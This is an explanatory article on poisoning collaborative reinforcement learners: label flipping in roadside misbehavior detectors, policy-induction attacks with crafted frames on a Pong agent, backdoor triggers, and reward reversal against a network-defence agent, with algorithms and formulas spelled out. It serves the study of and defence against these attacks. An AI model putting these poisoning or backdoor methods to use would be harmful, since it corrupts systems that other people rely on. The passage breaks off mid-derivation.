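# Label-Flipping and Policy-Induction Attacks on Collaborative Reinforcement Learning

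## How learners share what they learn, and how training can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to favour those that earn the most reward over time. In collaborative reinforcement learning, several agents share experience, policies, model updates or feedback so that none has to discover everything alone. However, anything one agent learns wrongly can then spread to the others.

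Poisoning is deliberate interference with training. Label flipping, a simple kind, changes the recorded correct answers for training examples but not the examples themselves. Policy induction makes a learner acquire a policy (a rule of behaviour) that the attacker chose. In the original form of the attack, the attacker does this through small, crafted changes to what the learner observes during training. Behzadan and Munir (2017) introduced policy induction in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, using it against an agent learning to play the video game Pong. Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2024) tried both attacks on roadside units that learn to detect false messages from vehicles, in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*.

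### A roadside unit as a learner

A roadside unit is a fixed computer beside a road that receives radio messages from passing vehicles. Each vehicle periodically broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading. Cryptography keeps outsiders from joining this exchange, but it can't stop an authenticated vehicle from reporting a false position, so the content of the messages must also be checked. In the design of Sedar and colleagues, the roadside unit learns to do this.

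At each time step, the unit is in a state $s_t$, which consists of recent message data and the unit's own earlier decisions. It picks an action $a_t$, either 1 to flag a message as malicious or 0 to accept it as genuine. Its policy π maps each state to an action. The unit then receives a reward $r_t$, which is $+a$ for catching a malicious message, $+b$ for accepting a genuine one, $-c$ for flagging a genuine one, and $-d$ for accepting a malicious one. All four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive, with $a > b$ and $d > c$, because a missed attack on a road can be dangerous, while a false alarm usually isn't.

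The next reward is only part of what the unit tries to maximise. The full quantity is the return, the sum of present and later rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 73% of its face value.

Q-learning is a way of finding a good policy without any model of how the traffic behaves. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it would get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects that estimate:

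$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the estimate. Suppose the unit flags a malicious message for a reward of 2, its old estimate was 3, and its best estimate for the next state is 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the better-informed figure is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 3 to 3.35. More than two thirds of that 6.5 comes from the learner's own estimate for the next state, and the rest comes from the actual reward.

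A table of such estimates would do if there were few states. Speeds and positions vary continuously, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network whose parameters θ determine the estimates. Training adjusts θ to shrink the squared difference between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a';\theta^-)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The second term is the bootstrapped value: the network's own estimate, fed back in as if it were data.

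Behzadan and Munir describe two techniques that keep this circular arrangement stable. The first is a replay memory. Consecutive observations are similar, which violates the usual assumption that training examples are independent, so a DQN stores each step as a record $(s, a, r, s')$ and trains on random batches of these records. The second is a separate target network $\hat{Q}$, which computes the targets. Small changes in the estimates can make the policy switch back and forth, so the target network's parameters θ⁻ stay frozen until the learner copies the current ones across at a fixed interval.

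Both devices help the effects of poisoning persist. A falsified record in the replay memory can be used in training many times, and an error that has reached the main network enters the targets at the next copy and stays there at least until the following copy.

### A false label gives a false reward

Sorting messages into genuine and malicious is usually a classification task. A classifier trains on examples with their correct answers, called labels, and adjusts itself directly whenever its answer differs from the label. Sedar and colleagues turn the task into reinforcement learning by using the label to set the reward. The agent chooses 0 or 1 based on a state that does not include the label. The training environment then compares that choice with the label and gives the agent one of the four numbers above as its reward.

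Whoever controls the labels therefore controls the rewards. With $a = d = 2$ and $b = c = 1$, values invented for this example that satisfy the required ordering, the unit receives +2 for flagging a correctly labelled malicious message and −2 for accepting it. If an attacker flips the label to "genuine", the unit receives −1 for flagging the same message and +1 for accepting it. The unchanged learning rule now pushes the unit towards accepting the message.

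The uneven rewards do give some protection. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a set of indistinguishable malicious messages carry flipped labels. On immediate rewards alone, flagging them remains the better choice as long as

$$(1-p)(a+d) > p(b+c), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d}$$

With the values above, the threshold is two thirds, and it is always above one half because $a > b$ and $d > c$. An attacker can still exceed it by concentrating the flips on messages that look alike. In the roadside study, the attacker picks misbehaving vehicles at random and flips the labels of their messages. If one of those vehicles has a recognisable pattern of its own, $p$ could be close to 1 for its messages even though the share of flipped labels in the whole dataset is modest.

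The task is slightly unusual for reinforcement learning because messages keep arriving whatever the unit decides. In the state as Sedar and colleagues define it, a decision affects later states only through the record of past decisions. Every training target still includes the bootstrapped value, but that value probably carries less information about consequences than it would in a game like Pong, where a move changes what happens next.

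### What learners share, and where an attacker gets in

The most direct way for units to share what they learn is to share their experience, the records $(s, a, r, s')$ themselves. A source unit passes on what it saw, did and received, and a receiving unit trains on those records alongside its own. Sedar and colleagues use this method. An attacker who falsifies rewards or observations at the source therefore corrupts part of the receiving unit's training data without tampering with that unit directly. Corruption can also be less direct. A source that has learned to act badly may send accurate records, but they come from a lopsided sample of situations.

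Learners can instead share learned policies, which the receiving unit can copy or use as a starting point. A policy has no individual records to inspect for tampering, so the receiver has to judge it by trying it out. Negative transfer occurs when shared knowledge of any kind leaves the receiver worse off than if it had learned alone. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when the source learned on traffic unlike the receiver's.

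In federated learning, many clients train one model together by sharing updates. Each client trains on its own data and sends its parameter changes to a server, which combines them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, and federated learning is vulnerable to both. An attacker can corrupt an honest client's data so that the client computes a harmful update, or can control a client and send whatever update does the most damage. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a malicious participant needs no direct access to the shared model, which makes the poisoning harder to detect and to trace to the attacker.

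Many learners can also train on one pool of feedback, meaning judgements about behaviour, such as a person's choice of the better of two answers. Zhao and colleagues list preference alignment, the stage at which a language model learns from such choices, among the stages of training that poisoned data can reach. The vulnerability is similar to the one in the roadside detector, because the recorded choice helps determine what the model is rewarded for, and an attacker can reverse it.

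### Who interferes, when, and with how much care

Poisoning corrupts a model during training, whereas evasion deceives a trained model with an altered input and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a vehicle commits evasion if it disguises its false messages well enough to get past a trained detector. If the same attacker corrupts the records from which the detector learns, the fault stays in the detector. Policy induction makes the distinction slightly less clear, because the attacker uses an evasion technique while the victim is still learning.

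The two attacks on roadside units also involve different attackers. For label flipping, Sedar and colleagues assume rogue insiders who contribute to the training data or have access to it. For policy induction, they assume an outsider who can alter the state before the agent observes it but can't tamper with the agent's parameters or reward function. In the DQN target, the insider falsifies $r$ and the outsider falsifies $s'$.

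Sedar and colleagues assume that the outside attacker knows the format of the inputs, the reward function and how often the victim refreshes its target network. They call the crafting technique black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows little or nothing about how a model trains, so "gray-box" would fit better on their scale.

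Corruption can be random or chosen, and one attack can combine the two. The roadside label flipper picks vehicles at random but only changes labels from malicious to genuine. An attacker with more knowledge could compute which examples to corrupt for the greatest effect. Vassilev and colleagues note that plain label flipping may need a large share of poisoned examples to degrade a model's overall performance, whereas methods that optimise the choice of poison may require knowledge of the model and its training data. The difference between random and chosen corruption is much larger for changes to inputs.

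### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs because they behave almost linearly. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by at most $\epsilon$ raises the output most by adding $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$.

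With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output moves by 1 even though no input moves by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the output by about 0.03.

A real network isn't linear, but over a small region it is often close enough. The fast gradient sign method puts the gradient of the loss in the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

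Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, θ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how the loss changes as each component of $x$ increases, and the sign function keeps only whether the loss rises or falls. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network.

This version pushes the network away from the right answer and leaves open where it ends up. To steer it towards a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker steps downhill on the loss for $t$:

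$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent towards the target class. The method is fast, but as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, it doesn't look for the smallest change that works, and taking several smaller steps gives better results. Policy induction needs the targeted version, with $t$ set to the action the attacker's policy π_adv would take. Sedar and colleagues print the untargeted formula, but the difference is slight when there are only two actions, because pushing the choice away from "malicious" moves it towards "genuine".

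Goodfellow and colleagues used crafted examples to raise the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% on a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% of the crafted digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the maxout network on crafted examples lowered its error on such examples to 17.9%. Training it on random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 90%, so noise was almost useless as a substitute for crafted examples.

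These results are for images, and the arithmetic depends heavily on the number of inputs. A vehicle message contains only a handful of numbers, compared with hundreds or thousands in an image. The roadside detector examines a sequence of messages at once, which helps the attacker by increasing the number of inputs, but a change too small to notice should still have less effect there than on an image.

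The formula also requires the gradient of the network under attack, which an outsider doesn't have. The outsider can build a replica and craft the input on that, and the input often works on the victim too. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the direction of the change matters far more than the exact point it reaches, and that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so they are vulnerable to changes in similar directions.

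They tested this by crafting examples on the maxout network and giving them to two other models. Over all the examples that had fooled the maxout network, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near the ones it knows, did so 16.0% of the time. When only the examples that both models in a comparison got wrong were counted, agreement with the maxout network rose to 84.6% for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network. This agreement matters for policy induction because an attacker who wants the victim to learn π_adv needs it to make the same error as the replica, while any error is enough for an attacker who only wants mistakes.

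Behzadan and Munir applied the idea to DQNs, using a replica that starts from random parameters and trains alongside the victim. This setting is harder than digit classification because both networks keep changing during the attack.

### Scoring a detector

To see what poisoning does to a detector, one has to count its decisions against the truth. Take "malicious" as the positive class. A true positive is a malicious message that the unit flags, and a true negative is a genuine message that it accepts. A false positive, or false alarm, is a genuine message that it flags. A false negative, or missed attack, is a malicious message that it accepts. (Sedar and colleagues sometimes use "false alarm" for both kinds of error.)

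Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious messages that the unit flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that the unit flags. The miss rate, which equals one minus recall, is the share of malicious messages that the unit accepts.

The table shows these measures for one detector before and after a poisoning attack made it more lenient. The example uses 1,000 invented messages, 100 of them malicious.

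| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 40 |
| Missed attacks | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 45 | 9 |
| True negatives | 855 | 891 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Precision | 64.0% | 81.6% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |

The detector now misses three times as many attacks, but its accuracy has barely changed and its precision has risen. Genuine messages outnumber malicious ones nine to one, so a few dozen fewer false alarms almost offset forty extra misses in the total number of errors. A detector that accepted every message would still be 90% accurate.

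Vassilev and colleagues write that operators can usually detect poisoning that degrades a whole model by monitoring measures like accuracy and recall. This works only if the labels used for scoring are clean. Suppose the 60 missed messages come from the same tampered records as the training data, so they are labelled "genuine". They would then count as true negatives, and the measured accuracy would be 99.1% and recall 100%, both higher than before the attack.

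## A crafted-input attack on an agent learning to play Pong

In 2017, Behzadan and Munir asked whether adversarial examples shown to a DQN during training could determine what it learned. They worried that someone who interfered with a drone's navigation training might be able to make it crash into things on purpose. But the agent they attacked was learning Pong, a game in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles and score when the other misses. Sedar and colleagues later adapted the attack to roadside units.

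### What the attacker can see and change

The attacker stands between the game and the learner, and can change the pixels of a frame before the learner sees it. The score and the learner's parameters are out of reach. Any pixel may change, but the size of the change must stay below a limit ε so that the attack is hard to notice. (Behzadan and Munir don't give a value for ε in the Pong experiments.)

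The attacker also has to act in time, by predicting the next frame, working faster than the learner takes in frames, or delaying each frame on its way. This is fairly easy in Behzadan and Munir's version of Pong, where the agent receives the screen only eight times a second. For attacks outside a game, they suggest rearranging objects or lighting certain areas with a laser pointer.

Like the outsider in the roadside study, the attacker starts out knowing the format of the inputs, the reward function and roughly how often the victim refreshes its target network. Behzadan and Munir point out that an attacker could estimate the reward function with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from observed behaviour. They assume the attacker doesn't know the victim's exact architecture, though an attacker could guess some of it. For example, a learner that takes images as input probably uses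 a convolutional network.

In *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, a later survey of security in deep reinforcement learning, Behzadan and Munir (2018) instead write that the attacker knows the architecture and has complete knowledge of the training environment. This description is closer to what they tested, because their transfer experiment used a second network with an architecture similar to the victim's.

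### From a losing policy to a crafted frame

Before the victim starts to play, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the same game with the reward reversed, so that losing a point earns +1 and winning one earns −1. The resulting policy, π_adv, is good at losing. The attacker also creates the replica at this stage, with random parameters.

The attack itself then runs alongside the victim's training. At each step, the attacker does the following:

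1. Observe the state $s_t$, the victim's action $a_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
2. Unless the game has ended, look up the action that π_adv would take in $s_{t+1}$.
3. Use the replica's target network to find a small change δ that makes this action look best in $s_{t+1} + \delta$.
4. Train the replica on the altered record, so that it keeps pace with the victim.
5. Show the altered state to the victim.

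The attacker also copies the replica's current parameters into the replica's target network at a fixed interval, so it helps to know how often the victim updates its own target network. As printed, the algorithm omits the discount factor from the replica's training target and adds δ to the next state twice. Both are presumably mistakes, since the paper's general formula for the target includes the discount, but anyone reproducing the attack must decide how to handle them.

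For step 3, Behzadan and Munir considered two crafting techniques, the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA). JSMA calculates how strongly each pixel affects each of the network's outputs, then changes the few pixels that do most to raise the desired action's output relative to the others. It takes more computation than the fast gradient sign method, but it can repeat this process until the desired action has the highest output.

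### Which part of the training target changes

With the crafted change included, the victim's target becomes

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1} + \delta,\, a';\, \theta^-)$$

The attacker changes only the bootstrapped value and leaves the reward unchanged. In Pong, the reward is zero except when someone scores, so the bootstrapped value is the entire learning target on most steps.

Suppose the target network values "up" at 0.6, "stand" at 0.4 and "down" at 0.3 in the true next state. With γ = 0.99 and no reward, the training target is 0.594. The attacker wants "down" and finds a δ that raises its value to 0.7 while leaving the others lower. The target is now 0.693, so the victim raises its estimate of whatever move it has just made. However, the attacker only needs "down" to have the highest value. A different δ might give "down" 0.5 and push the other two below that, which would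 lower the target to 0.495. The attacker therefore controls which action looks best in the next state, but not necessarily whether the training target rises or falls.

The update changes the estimate for $a_t$, the move already made, while the attacker crafts the input to influence the next move, so it isn't entirely obvious how the victim learns π_adv. Behzadan and Munir argue that if the attacker crafts both the current and the next state so that the training error is smallest for some action, the policy shifts towards that action. They don't derive this formally.

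The victim's behaviour probably matters as well. The crafted frame enters the training target and is also the frame on which the victim acts next. If the change that fooled the replica also fools the victim, the victim moves "down", misses the ball, and stores that experience. Its replay memory then fills with the kind of play π_adv would produce and contains few examples of winning. The effect should grow over time, because a DQN starts by choosing actions at random and gradually does so less often. Behzadan and Munir write that their attack relies on this.

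The true rewards work against the attack, because the victim receives −1 for every lost point, which should teach it that its last few moves were bad. The attacker has to counteract this by using an up-to-date replica to craft new changes at every step. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the victim ends up preferring π_adv's moves or merely fails to learn good ones.

### Three experiments on one game

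Behzadan and Munir wrote their own version of Pong, in which the agent played a simple rule-based opponent and could move up, move down or stay still. Each state was a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels, which gives the attacker 25,600 numbers to adjust. Without an attack, the agent needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80% of the time.

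They first checked whether crafted frames could fool a DQN. They saved copies of the target network at regular intervals during training, drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from the replay memory, and tried to make the network select a randomly chosen action instead of the one it currently rated highest. JSMA succeeded every time, at every stage of training. The fast gradient sign method, with a fixed limit on the change, became about one percent less successful with every 100,000 observations. The crafting algorithm had direct access to the network under attack, so the test measured vulnerability under the best conditions for the attacker.

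They then trained a second network on the same replay memory and gave it the same crafted frames. With each technique, more than 70% of the changes also affected the second network. This supports the use of a replica, but the two networks had similar architectures and identical training data. Behzadan and Munir also don't specify whether "affected" means that the second network chose the intended action or just a different one, and policy induction needs the intended action.

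The last experiment tested the full attack, using JSMA to craft the inputs and a replica that learned from the victim's observations. A graph in the original paper shows that the attacked agent soon earned less reward than an unattacked one and kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, add that the two reward curves separated after 12 epochs of training. In their 2018 survey, they write that the attack produced an always-losing policy in almost as many training steps as an agent normally needs to reach its best performance.

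The result shows that crafted frames can ruin an agent's training performance, but it is weaker evidence that the agent learned the attacker's policy. An agent that has learned nothing also loses, and Behzadan and Munir don't report how often the victim's moves matched those of π_adv. They measured reward while the attack continued, so the graph doesn't separate any lasting change in the network from the immediate effect of the crafted frames. They also didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size. They tested only one simple game, and the victim would have been only about even with its opponent after ordinary training.

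A few months later, Kos and Song (2017) compared crafted changes with random noise in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, but they attacked an agent that had already learned Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, while crafted changes were effective at much lower levels (Kos and Song tested 0.001 and 0.005). The agent's parameters stayed fixed while they measured the damage, although later papers, including some by Behzadan and Munir, cite the work as a training-time attack.

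### Recovery when only some frames are altered

An attacker who has to alter every frame needs uninterrupted access to the learner. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) examines attacks that alter each frame only with probability $p$. The experiments use Pong and Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

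The design differs from the original attack in several ways. The attacker had full access to the victim's network, so it needed no replica. It did not try to induce a policy, and instead used the untargeted fast gradient sign method to push the agent away from its preferred action, with changes to the input limited to 0.004. The attacks began only when the agent was at or near its best performance.

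| Share of frames altered | During training | Afterwards, on clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | Performance fell, then recovered | Almost as good as an agent never attacked |
| 80% or 100% | No recovery within the experiment | Severely worse |

The test on clean frames is the most useful part because the original experiment had no such test. Agents trained under heavy attack still played badly after the attack stopped, so the damage was in the network. This doesn't mean they had learned a policy the attacker chose, since this attacker had no target policy.

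Behzadan and Munir attribute the recovery to the replay memory. In their account, the agent can adapt once it has collected enough altered frames for its training batches to represent them properly. This can't be the whole explanation, because at $p = 0.8$ the agent collects altered frames twice as fast as at $p = 0.4$ and should recover sooner, yet it didn't recover at all. Perhaps the agent also needs enough unaltered frames to keep earning rewards it can learn from.

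The threshold, somewhere between 40% and 80%, may not hold for other learners either. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent with crafted changes to every frame, and it played well again. Their agent used A3C, which trains a policy directly from the experience of several copies of the agent playing in parallel, and their changes were a different size.

An attacker can do better than choosing frames at random. Kos and Song compared altering every tenth frame with altering only frames in which the agent's estimate of its prospects was high. Each approach altered about 120 frames per game, but the second did far more damage. They tested a trained agent, but if the result carries over to training, an attacker who chooses frames this way could probably prevent recovery while altering fewer frames than an attacker who chooses at random.

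The recovery study also found that agents trained under attack coped better with attacks after training. Behzadan and Munir tested this with the same technique and limit they had used in training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) tested the idea against a stronger attack on four Atari games. It trained DQNs with half of the frames under attack, citing Behzadan and Munir for the method, and then attacked them with ten small gradient steps per frame instead of a single larger one. It found this kind of training "mostly ineffective under strong attacks". The extra robustness seems largely limited to weak attacks like the one used in training.

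### Noise in the network's parameters as a defence

In their original paper, Behzadan and Munir doubted that existing defences for classifiers would stop policy induction, and suggested changing how the agent explores. A standard DQN explores by taking a random action with a probability that shrinks over time, known as epsilon-greedy exploration. The alternative they went on to test is called NoisyNet. It adds noise to the network's parameters, so that each weight becomes

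$$w = \mu + \sigma \xi$$

where ξ is random and the network learns both μ and σ. The agent always takes the action it currently rates best, but the ratings vary with the noise, and this makes it try different things.

Parameter noise could plausibly hinder an attacker who relies on a replica. The noise keeps shifting the victim's parameters so that the replica doesn't match them, and a change crafted on the replica should therefore fool the victim less often.

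*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) compared standard DQN and NoisyNet agents on three Atari games, training two models of each kind per game. The attacker used a replica of the agent and the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The attack began once the agent's estimates were converging. The standard DQN got worse in all three games. NoisyNet got worse by considerably less, and in Assault the attack had almost no effect on it. The paper presents these results only as graphs, and with so few models it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to chance.

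Their findings also conflict on one point. In the 2018 experiments, NoisyNet resisted attacks after training better than the standard DQN, even when the attacker had full access to the network. In the recovery study a year earlier, the standard DQN did better under such an attack, possibly because the agents in that study had trained under attack. Parameter noise therefore looks promising against replicas, where there is a clear reason for it to work, but its benefit is uncertain against an attacker who can read the parameters.

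### What later work confirmed and revised

Nobody seems to have rerun the original Pong attack, but later researchers tested several of the ideas behind it, including whether the results for DQNs apply to other learners. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) attacked trained agents on four Atari games and found all of them vulnerable, but agents trained with A3C or with TRPO, another method that adjusts the policy directly, seemed more resistant than DQNs.

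Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) report in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* that altering states with the fast gradient sign method doesn't work as a poisoning attack on policy-based learners, because these learners choose their actions with too much randomness.

Sun and colleagues also criticised the design of the 2017 attack, arguing that it treats actions like a classifier's labels and ignores how an action affects what happens later. In their example, an attacker lures an agent into a move that has a poor immediate reward but leads to large rewards later.

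This criticism is only partly fair. Behzadan and Munir trained π_adv on long-run reversed reward, so the choice of which action to induce accounts for later consequences. But their attack doesn't plan around the learning process. It alters every frame, whether or not it matters, and doesn't account for how an altered record will change the victim's next update. Sun and colleagues designed their attack to do both. It imitates the learner, predicts its next policy under different kinds of poisoning, and uses a limited budget on the training rounds in which the learner is easiest to disrupt.

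The best evidence that altered observations can teach a chosen action comes from Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*. They wanted an agent that plays normally except in one particular state, where it takes an action of the attacker's choice. Their technique, gradient alignment, alters training frames so that the update the agent computes from them also moves it towards the unwanted action. The attacker minimises

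$$1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{train} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{adv}}{|\nabla_\theta L_{train}|\,|\nabla_\theta L_{adv}|}$$

where $L_{train}$ is the agent's ordinary training loss and $L_{adv}$ is low when the agent takes the unwanted action in the chosen state. The expression is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, and in that case ordinary training also does the attacker's work. The rewards and the agent's actions stay as they were.

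They tested this on agents trained with PPO, another policy-based method, in the submarine game Seaquest. In the chosen state, the unpoisoned agents usually moved up and right while firing. They averaged a reward of 1,696 per game. The table shows how often agents took the attacker's action instead, after the attacker altered a quarter of the training frames by at most 1 or 8 brightness steps out of 255.

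| Attacker's action | No poisoning | Limit of 1 | Limit of 8 | Average reward, limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10% | 77.36% | 92.51% | 948 |
| Down | 0.05% | 30.09% | 65.55% | 858 |
| Up and right | 6.14% | 76.33% | 88.00% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 0.04% | 78.64% | 85.34% | 842 |

These figures measure the choice of action directly, which the Pong experiment didn't. Three of the four stronger attacks also roughly halved the agent's reward, which might reveal the poisoning. A second version of the attack tied the action to a pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. In Breakout, altering 5% of the training frames made agents take the attacker's action between 97% and 99.5% of the time when the pattern appeared, with only a small loss in normal play.

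However, Foley and colleagues gave the attacker access to the victim's parameters. When they crafted the changes on a separate agent instead, the victim did not take the intended action in any of the four cases, even with every training frame altered. They suspect the attack failed because the two agents were at different stages of training and had started from different random parameters.

This failure doesn't refute the 2017 transfer result, because gradient alignment requires more of the replica. The crafted frame in the Pong attack only has to look similar to both networks, whereas in gradient alignment it has to produce the right parameter update in both, which depends on the details of each network. Still, the failure shows that an attacker can't assume a replica will work, particularly when the goal is a specific action.

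Other attacks change the reward itself, which was an obstacle in Pong because the attacker could alter only observations. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed that changing the rewards alone is enough to force a chosen policy on a learner that trains on a fixed set of records. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended targeted reward poisoning to deep learners that train as they act, without requiring knowledge of the learning algorithm.

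Much of the recent work concerns backdoors, in which the agent misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, such as the vertical lines in Breakout. The attack in *TooBadRL* (2025) periodically replaces the agent's action with the attacker's while the trigger is present, so that the replay memory contains direct examples of the unwanted behaviour. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker is an opponent in the same game who rewards the victim's unwanted actions by deliberately losing, and so needs no access to the victim's observations or rewards. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) found that agents trained to imitate recorded demonstrations are also vulnerable, and that a trigger in about 2.3% of the training data is enough for a strong backdoor. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines the conditions under which reward poisoning is possible, and *CS-GBA*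 (2026) studies backdoors in agents that learn from stored data.

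## Reversed rewards in an agent that defends a computer network

The attacker in the Pong experiment could alter what the agent saw but not the score. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) tests both kinds of tampering on an agent that learns to defend a computer network against an intruder. The researchers reversed the sign of some rewards during training and, in separate experiments, falsified some of the agent's readings. Reversed rewards only slowed the agent down, while false readings left it saving a handful of nodes instead of about twenty. However, the two attacks had very different budgets, so the gap between their effects is hard to interpret.

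### What the defender sees, does and earns

In software-defined networking, a central program called the controller manages the network's switches and can reconfigure the network at any time. The agent acts through this controller. In the 2018 experiments, it defends an emulated network of 32 nodes and 48 links. An intruder has already compromised three nodes and spreads from neighbour to neighbour towards a critical server. The agent has to keep the intruder away from the server while keeping as many other nodes as possible uncompromised and connected to the server.

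The state is a list of 80 zeros and ones that records whether the intruder holds each node and whether each link is on. The node readings come from a detection system that catches 90% of compromises and, before any poisoning, raises no false alarms. At each step the agent takes one of 68 actions. It can isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, choose among three locations for the server, or do nothing. Isolating a node blocks the intruder's path, but it can also cut off healthy nodes.

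The reward depends on whether the server is safe, how many nodes can still reach it, how many the intruder holds, whether the agent has moved the server, and whether the action was valid. The same group gives a formula for a later version of the task: Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, set the reward to −1 if the intruder takes the server or the action is invalid, and otherwise to

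$$r_t = 1 - \alpha\beta^t\,\frac{U_t}{|N|} - \beta^t r_c\,C_t - r_m m_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the number of nodes that can't reach the server, $|N|$ is the total number of nodes, and $C_t$ is the number the intruder has just taken, each with a penalty of $r_c$. Moving the server has a penalty of $r_m$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the agent moves it and 0 otherwise. The constants α and β are at least 1. When β is above 1, the same losses bring a larger penalty at later steps.

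In 2018, Han and colleagues trained an A3C agent and a double DQN agent on the smaller computer network. A double DQN uses its main neural network to choose the best next action and its target network to value that action, which corrects the tendency of ordinary DQNs to overestimate the value of actions. Without poisoning, each agent learned to isolate four nodes. The double DQN preserved 21 nodes and the A3C agent preserved 20.

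### Reversing a reward compared with flipping a label

Flipping a label in the roadside detector reverses the sign of the reward. The network defender has no labels, so an attacker must reverse the reward directly to get the same effect. With α = β = 1 and $r_c$ = 0.1, values invented for illustration, the agent earns 0.775 when four of 32 nodes are cut off and the intruder has just taken one. Reversing the reward turns this into −0.775, close to the −1 the agent would normally receive for losing the server. Losing the server would then earn +1, the most the agent can earn.

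Reversing a reward is not exactly equivalent to flipping a label. A flipped label punishes one of the detector's two actions and rewards the other, so it is clear which action the detector will learn to take. A reversed reward applies only to the recorded action, which is one of 68. It can make a good action look bad, but it doesn't indicate which of the other 67 the agent should take instead.

### Choosing rewards by the gradient of the loss

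The attacker waits until the double DQN has drawn a batch of records for training, then looks for the reward whose reversal will increase the training loss. For one record, the loss is the square of the error

$$e = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\big) - Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The gradient of $e^2$ with respect to the reward is $2e$, so the record with the largest gradient is the one where the network's prediction was furthest off. The attacker considers only records in which $r$ and $e$ have opposite signs, and reverses the reward in the one with the largest gradient. Han and colleagues limited the attack to 5% of all the agent's records, with one to five reversals per training iteration.

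The reversal changes the error from $e$ to $e - 2r$, so the loss rises by

$$(e-2r)^2 - e^2 = 4r(r-e)$$

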